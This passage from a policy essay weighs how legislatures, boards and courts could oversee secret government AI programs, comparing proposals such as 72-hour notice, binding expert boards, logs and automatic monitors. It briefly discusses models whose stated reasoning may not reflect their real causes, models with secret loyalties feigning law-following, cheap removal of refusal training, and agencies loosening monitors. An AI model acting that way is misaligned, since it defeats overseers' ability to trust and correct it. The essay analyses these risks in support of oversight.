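If a committee found something wrong, it would have to stop a program that was already running. This can be technically quick, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. But the Commerce Department, which prompted that shutdown, had legal authority over the company, while a congressional committee cannot order an agency to switch off its servers.

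Congress usually controls programs through funding, which works best when a program needs a lot of money every year. A frontier model costs the most before it is finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in used about $50 of computing, which any agency could afford. Congress could prevent the training of a successor by refusing funds, but it would have much less practical control over the existing model. An agency that kept using the model after such a refusal would be breaking the law, as the White House staff who supplied the contras arguably were, but someone would still have to notice the violation.

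Switching off a model gets harder the longer a committee waits. After a year or two, analysts may depend on it for their daily work, and other agencies may have built their own tools on it. Shutting it down would then do real damage, and members would expect to be blamed if an attack followed. Forethought makes the related point that a government that gets all its AI from one centralised project has no alternative if that project's systems turn out to be compromised.

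Judge Walton of the FISA court could restrict the NSA's searches of telephone records in 2009 because the agency needed the court's approval to continue. An agency that has its own AI model can keep running it without renewed permission from anyone.

### Complete records and AI readers

There is also a serious argument that AI could make secret programs easier to supervise than they have ever been. People forget, lie and avoid writing things down, whereas an AI system can keep a record of every instruction it receives and everything it does. Forethought's policy paper calls AI systems "in principle much more auditable than humans", because they write out much of their reasoning and other AI systems can search the records for suspicious behaviour.

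Such records would have helped past investigators, who learned that the CIA had destroyed some files and that the FBI could not find others. Investigators could also have used help reading the records, since the Senate's interrogation study took more than five years. An AI system could search the material for that study in a small fraction of the time and point staff to the cables that contradicted what the CIA had told Congress, though staff would still have to check its work. Committee staffs are small, so this help would probably be worth more to them than to the agencies.

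*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) makes a similar case about government in general. Caputo argues that since the first federal railway regulator was created in 1887, agencies have needed more expertise to deal with new technology, and each gain in expertise has made them harder for judges and legislators to understand. Courts settled for checking that agencies had followed the right procedure. Caputo thinks AI could let overseers examine the substance of agency decisions again by translating technical material, pointing out the assumptions behind a decision, and cheaply answering questions about a huge record. He believes existing systems could do the basic work, given proper testing and legal safeguards.

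He is writing mainly about agencies that explain themselves in public and get sued. His argument is weaker for a secret program. Its managers would decide what the system logged and how long they kept the logs. Even a legal duty to keep records may fail if officials can define an activity as falling outside it, as happened with the FBI's filtering tools. A model's written reasoning may not be the true cause of what it did. And if committee staff had to use the program's own model on the program's own computers, they would be relying on the system they were investigating to summarise the evidence.

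A separate model from another developer, running on machines that Congress controlled, would avoid some of these problems, but it would not make members care about the results. Caputo says being able to understand government is only "a precondition" for holding it accountable, and Forethought lists "waking up lawmakers" among the work still to do. The House subcommittee that heard about COINTELPRO from Hoover himself could understand him without any tools but lacked the will to ask more.

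### Whether to build one at all

People who accept most of these points still disagree about whether a government should have such a program. A congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Forethought thinks a single project could reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety, and better protect its models from foreign spies, but it would still avoid centralising AI "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". If a government went ahead, Forethought would want legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries, to oversee the project. It would also want formal limits on how officials use the models, and no single official with too much power.

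The opposing view is that no oversight would be enough. Some people hold it because they distrust government control of technology in general, but a narrower argument follows from Forethought's own reasoning. If a single project gets far enough ahead, outsiders can't check it and its own audits can't be trusted. Adding committee members, judges or inspectors would not solve this, because none of them would have a comparable system to examine it with. On this view, the only reliable safeguard is to keep any project from getting that far ahead, and a secret national program might be the most likely to get there.

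The answer therefore depends a good deal on how large a lead such a program could get and keep. In 2026 the leads were short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, and downloadable models were less than a year behind. While leads stay this short, a committee could hire outsiders with models good enough to examine the government's. Leads might grow if AI systems start to speed up AI research substantially, or if the government merges the leading companies' work into one classified project, which would also leave the committee without outsiders to hire.

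## Proposals to adapt the model to AI, and how each would fare

Proposals for supervising a secret government AI program mostly reuse existing arrangements, such as a reporting deadline, an expert board or a court. Nobody can try them out on a program the public doesn't know about, but the intelligence scandals since the 1950s offer a rough test. A reform that would have changed nothing about Iran-Contra or the CIA's interrogations probably wouldn't do much to improve the supervision of AI either.

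### Telling legislators within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues would give governments 72 hours to notify a cleared legislative committee after authorising certain AI-driven cyberattacks. The rule would apply to systems that can start an attack without a person approving it at the time, if the attack might affect civilian infrastructure. Officials would confirm in the notice that they had identified who authorised the system and which commander was responsible, and had weighed whether the likely harm was proportionate. They would also describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the classified evidence. The committee would then publish a censored summary.

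Officials could easily fill such a notice with stock phrases, so the committee could also question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the review. Malik and colleagues reason that a false document is easy to write, while several people would struggle to keep up a false story through repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight. One discouraging precedent is from 1986, when Oliver North misled House committee members in person and they dropped the matter. The committee might have done better if it had also questioned the people working under him.

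The executive branch would still decide whether a system qualified. Malik and colleagues address part of this problem by arguing that the duty should begin at authorisation, because officials could otherwise avoid it by never finishing their internal review. But an agency could also avoid the duty by having someone click "approve" before each attack, however little that person understood. The FBI's filtering tools bypassed the 2024 search rules in a similar way.

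With a 72-hour deadline, Congress might also receive the notice well after an attack had ended, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on the AI Security Institute's hardest network took a little over five hours. Members could then investigate that attack and perhaps prevent the next one.

### What other legislatures may hear

Malik and colleagues checked whether six legislative bodies could lawfully receive this notice. Five already have access to secrets and meet behind closed doors. However, most are not allowed to examine a particular operation while it is under way.

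| Legislative body | Main legal obstacle to a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australian joint committee on intelligence | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
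| German parliamentary oversight panel | It oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
| US intelligence committees | None for covert actions, but military operations go to other committees |

By this count, at most one of the six could receive the notice today. Malik and colleagues think this reflects a bargain in which governments gave legislators access to secrets in return for their agreement not to second-guess operations in progress. Despite their failures, the American committees have a legal right to advance notice, which most of their counterparts abroad lack.

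Malik and colleagues would like other countries to copy a rule from Canada, which the comparison discusses but does not score. Canada's committee of parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons and must allow the review once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require that the committee be notified at the start. If a minister authorised an AI-driven attack on a Monday, the committee would have the record by Thursday, and the minister could postpone its review only while the attack continued.

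Unlike the Canadian rule, the American 180-day rule has no end point, because a president can keep renewing it. But the Canadian rule would work less well for a model that runs for years, since a minister could call that whole period one ongoing operation.

The comparison is weaker evidence than its neat result suggests. Malik and colleagues scored the six bodies themselves, then had three copies of a language model score them separately. The copies mostly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.82 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). But they matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53 percent of cases, and they agreed poorly on whether each body can compel evidence. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement tells us less than agreement among three lawyers would. On the main question, all three copies gave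 a clear yes only to the United States and a partial yes to Germany. Malik and colleagues accept that scoring by a model does not replace a check by a second person.

They also overlook the Pentagon's duty, under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, to report such operations within 48 hours. That period starts only after the operation, so notice at authorisation would still be new. Congress could also build on the quarterly report required by the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, in which the Pentagon gives the combined results of its legal reviews of such weapons.

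### Was Congress told about Stuxnet?

One of Malik and colleagues' main examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and became public in 2010. They state flatly that no congressional committee heard about the operation beforehand, citing a 2012 book by the New York Times reporter David Sanger. But they note that no record of who authorised Stuxnet has become public. Without such records, outsiders can't be sure who was notified either.

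Some reporting from 2008 suggests otherwise. That year Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that congressional leaders had agreed to spend up to $400 million on secret operations against Iran under a finding signed by President Bush (Democracy Now!'s *Hersh* summarises the article). The Real News Network quotes a source who told Hersh that the finding focused on "undermining Iran's nuclear ambitions". The passage reproduced in The Nation's *Shaking Up Pandora's Box in Iran* describes support for dissident groups and spying on the nuclear program. None of these accounts mentions a computer worm, so the leaders may have approved a broad plan without hearing about Stuxnet.

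Dianne Feinstein's reaction to Sanger's book suggests that the Senate committee knew little. According to KQED's *David Sanger's 'Confront and Conceal'* (2012), she said she had learned more classified information from the book than from chairing the committee. Perhaps a few leaders heard something general and most members heard nothing, much as happened with the wiretapping after 2001. If so, with a 72-hour notice more people would have known about Stuxnet, but they would have lacked the evidence needed to judge it.

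### Tighter rules for covert action

In a February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest propose requiring presidents to tell more members of Congress about covert operations, and to tell them sooner. The aim is to help the United States persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a frightened rival might attack first. Under the new rules, breaking a promise of restraint would do a president more political damage, so rivals might find the promise easier to believe.

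The proposed changes would replace "a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline and end the president's power to renew restricted briefings after 180 days. The committees on armed services and foreign affairs would also be told about any covert action that might amount to a use of force. The defense secretary could no longer use "waived" status, which limits some information to four people on each committee, for secret Pentagon programs derived from AI.

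A fixed deadline would have removed the Reagan administration's main legal defense in the Iran-Contra affair, though a president determined to hide the arms sales might have broken even a clear rule. Ending the 180-day renewals could have made more difference to the CIA's interrogation program. The agency first briefed leaders of the House committee on September 4, 2002. If a firm 180-day limit had run from that briefing, every member of both committees would have heard about the techniques by March 3, 2003, three and a half years earlier than they did. The CIA might have given them the same inaccurate account, but the members could have sent staff to read the cables.

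Notifying more committees would partly restore the system Congress abandoned in 1980, when the CIA complained that eight committees could not keep a secret. The changes to covert-action reporting wouldn't cover an NSA model that only helped analysts, because helping analysts is not covert action. Patell and Guest add that special rules for AI weapons could alert rivals that they were coming, although they think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

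A legal definition written for soldiers could easily fail to cover AI. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI system might carry out a devastating attack in an afternoon without any soldiers, and the bill would not have applied. The law journal note *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* suggests a simpler default for cyberattacks, under which the covert-action rules would apply unless Congress had authorised force against the target. Congress moved in the opposite direction in 2018, when it classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from those rules.

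### An expert board that could refuse

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts, and the project could not go ahead without the board's permission. Staff would have to apply before training a model with more computing power than was used for earlier models, using it inside the project, or connecting it to new systems or data.

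Each time, staff would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The most consequential decisions would need more than a simple majority of the board. If staff could not make a convincing case, work on the model would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such pauses because nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model far more advanced than today's.

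Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five experts whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department has to respond to that board's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board's decisions to be binding, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are.

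This board could stop the project, which congressional committees have often been unable to do even when they knew about a program. Judge Walton had the same kind of power over the NSA in 2009. But the board's authority would cover technical safety and leave strategic uses to others. Most past scandals involved officials misusing tools that worked well. Such a board might have approved the NSA's wiretapping equipment without asking whose calls it would intercept.

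Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her paper's scope. Harris and Harris (2025) address it in *America's Superintelligence Project* by calling for controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the system unchecked.

Independent members would also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and suggests looking in independent research groups because the project may already employ many of the companies' experts. Few people would qualify, and the project would probably want to hire them too. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy likewise exchanged staff with the commission it oversaw. A president could also try to dismiss these experts, just as one dismissed the privacy board's Democrats in 2025.

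Her reporting rules might be easier to adopt than the board. Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any dangerous ability on a list. The rules would specify which tests staff must run. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the government's system for emergency intelligence, which in its first year cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

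Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending these reports to the board, the executive branch and the project's own auditors. If Congress also received them, it would not have to wait up to six months to learn that a model could break into hardened networks.

### Asking Congress first

Congress could also approve AI systems itself. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban AI from certain sensitive government work until it has approved a specific system. His candidates for the ban include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. He compares the approval to Senate confirmation, reasoning that if one AI system does the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department.

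Suppose the FBI wanted a system that combined phone, mortgage and camera records to find unsolved crimes. It could build and test the system without permission. The president would then send Congress a description of the model, the test results, the permitted users and the safeguards. Members would negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law approving the system, perhaps for two years. Officials or suppliers who knowingly used an unapproved system could face prosecution.

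A rule like this might have forced a vote in 2006, when the FISA court approved the bulk collection of telephone records based on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. But members might still have voted without knowing enough, as they did in 2008, when Congress rewrote the surveillance law before most of them understood what the NSA had been doing.

O'Keefe wants a congressional AI research office with cleared experts, secure computers, and separate staff for the majority and the minority. He doubts that the office alone would make an inattentive Congress care. Caputo likewise thinks AI tools could help members question a complicated record, but doubts that the tools alone would make them care.

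The exemption for testing could also become a loophole, because an agency might keep a model in "development" for years while using it on real cases. Congress would need to define carefully what counts as a test. O'Keefe's list leaves out most foreign operations, including strikes like the one that hit the school in Minab.

### Records, alerts and insiders

Forethought proposes requiring complete logs of the government's use of AI and making them federal records. The FBI's filtering tool shows the need for such logs, because it left auditors nothing to check. With logs, the Pentagon might also have been able to identify which of its strikes had used AI. Officials can still destroy records they are supposed to keep, so copies would be safer with someone outside the program.

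Forethought also proposes that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a body like the FISA court. This would be a fire alarm that works without a human witness, and a heavily automated agency might badly need one.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. The committee would receive 100 false alerts a day, or about 3,000 a month, and could easily miss a single real abuse among them. Another AI system could sort the alerts, but someone would have to check that system too. The agency might also loosen the monitor's settings, so outsiders would need to test it regularly with staged violations.

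Another of Forethought's proposals would let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a project's staff a way to dispute safety decisions internally, modelled on a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would hear the complaint, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. She would also protect people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute.

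These protections might have given the lawyers and analysts who worried about warrantless wiretapping a safer way to raise their concerns than going to the New York Times. They would not have helped with COINTELPRO, because J. Edgar Hoover told a House subcommittee about that program and its members did nothing.

Forethought also wants the GAO to audit AI in national security agencies. The GAO works for Congress, so agency heads cannot dismiss its staff. But its 2025 review of security clearances took more than two years, and an AI model may be very different after that long. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the GAO or ordinary inspectors general have the technical knowledge for this work, and suggests a special inspector general for the project.

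### A privacy board, a joint committee or a court

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposes expanding the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or creating a similar board for AI. Every agency would name a senior official to notify the board of existing and planned AI systems. The board could examine training data, tests and models, and recommend that an agency stop using a system.

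The notices would help overseers learn that a program exists. But the privacy board's record is modest. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, to cover all US counterterrorism programs except covert operations. Only the chairman worked full time, and vacancies often left the board unable to act. Its report on the collection of telephone records was excellent, but it came after Snowden had exposed the program. The Just Security article recommends full-time members and a much larger budget, but neither would have prevented the 2025 dismissals.

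A joint committee on AI, with the right to be kept "fully and currently informed", could oversee a model at whichever agency used it. At present, a model that moved from the NSA to the Pentagon or the Energy Department could pass from one set of committees to another. The joint committee's members would also have time to learn the subject, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

Members of a joint committee on AI would also have similar reasons to promote the technology they oversee, because data centres bring investment to their states and both parties want to beat China. Congress could reduce this risk by leaving subsidies and industrial policy to other committees and giving those committees access to the same classified files. The joint committee would then be weaker than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was, but other members of Congress could correct it.

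A court modelled on the FISA court could approve particular high-stakes uses, such as running a model on Americans' messages. An agency would submit its rules, its list of users and its test results. Permission would expire unless a judge renewed it. The court could order changes without needing a majority in Congress.

Based on the FISA court's record, judges would probably be good at finding faults in written rules but poor at noticing when an agency had misdescribed its system. A technical adviser with direct access to the AI model could catch some of these errors by running thousands of test cases. No adviser could have questioned the FBI's agents that way during the Carter Page affair. But a president could keep a program from the court altogether, as George W. Bush did in 2001.

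### Models that refuse illegal orders

Another proposal is to train government AI systems to follow the law even when an official tells them not to. O'Keefe has argued for this. Forethought supports more work on it but says nobody has settled which laws the systems should follow or how they should judge doubtful cases.

A law-following model might have refused to open mail for the CIA, whose officials knew it was illegal. The interrogation and wiretapping programs are harder cases, because government lawyers had declared them lawful in written opinions. A model trained to accept those opinions would have helped carry out the programs, but if it had been trained to reject them, software would have been overruling the president's lawyers, which many people who oppose torture would still find alarming.

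O'Keefe also warns that the law will always have gaps and that capable models will be good at finding them. The training is also fragile because, as Patell and Guest note, someone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the usual methods of making it refuse requests. An agency with its own copy could do this in secret, and a model with a secret loyalty might only pretend to follow the law. Legal training would be a useful extra safeguard, but overseers would have to keep checking that it was still there.

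### Leaks, delay and presidential power

Officials' most familiar objection to wider notice is that Congress leaks. The Stuxnet disclosures are a poor example because, as WORLD's *Leakage* recounts, congressional leaders of both parties condemned the leak, and Senator John McCain blamed the administration. Malik and colleagues reply that the notice they propose would contain conclusions and no underlying evidence. That would limit the damage from a leak, but also what members can check. Giving a few expert staff the full file would probably be a better compromise than giving every member a vague summary.

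Delay is a stronger objection. The 72-hour notice would not delay an operation, but a board, a court or a vote in Congress could. Forethought accepts that some rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and worries about falling behind foreign competitors. O'Keefe would let Congress approve routine updates in advance, so that an agency could fix a security flaw without a new vote. A court could allow emergency use first and review it within days, as the FISA court does. Deadlock would still be a serious risk under O'Keefe's plan. In 2026, Congress could not agree even on renewing Section 702.

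Presidents also claim constitutional authority over secrets and military operations. Experience with cyber operations suggests that they will accept a duty to report more readily than a veto. According to Federal News Network, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties introduced a bill on cyber notification because they felt the Pentagon had not kept them informed. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, thinks Congress and the executive branch have cooperated effectively on these rules. But in the 2018 cyber law, Congress stated that it was not limiting the defense secretary's authority to conduct operations.

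A board or court with binding authority would probably face a legal challenge, especially if it tried to block a military operation abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to avoid this conflict by keeping her board out of strategic decisions, and O'Keefe does so by focusing on domestic uses. Either plan would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Forethought suggests using the annual defense and intelligence bills, which presidents find harder to veto.

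Finally, reporting rules might discourage agencies from using AI to defend their networks. Malik and colleagues exempt purely defensive tools for this reason. But the same model can find flaws to fix or to exploit, and an agency could call either use defensive. Existing law is broader. PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations* explains that the 48-hour rule covers some defensive operations as well as offensive ones. Congress could reasonably apply the same rule to AI, because notice given afterwards would not slow an urgent defense.

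The table compares the proposals on the four tests, assuming that Congress adopted each one alone.

| Proposal | Is the overseer told? | Does it understand? | Is it independent? | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour notice | Yes, for some cyberattacks | Partly, by questioning technical staff | Yes | Only with Congress's existing powers |
| Tighter covert-action rules | More members, sooner | Little change | Yes | Little change |
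| Binding expert board | Yes | Yes | Doubtful if a president can dismiss members | Yes, on technical safety |
| Approval by Congress | Yes, before sensitive domestic uses | Only with new expert staff | Yes | Yes |
| Logs and automatic alerts | Yes, unless the agency disables them | Only with help sorting alerts | Depends on who controls the monitor | No new power |
| Protected disclosure | If an insider comes forward | Often, with the insider's help | Yes | No new power |
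| GAO audits | If agencies give access | Only with more technical staff | Yes | Can only recommend |
| AI board like the privacy board | Yes, through agency notices | Yes, if well funded | Weak after the 2025 dismissals | Can only recommend |
| Joint committee on AI | Yes, across agencies | Yes, over time | At risk of becoming a promoter | Yes, through legislation |
| FISA-style court | Only what the agency submits | Partly, with technical advisers | Yes | Yes, by refusing permission |
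| Law-following models | The model sees its own instructions | Partly; it may lack context | No; the agency controls its training | Yes, by refusing |
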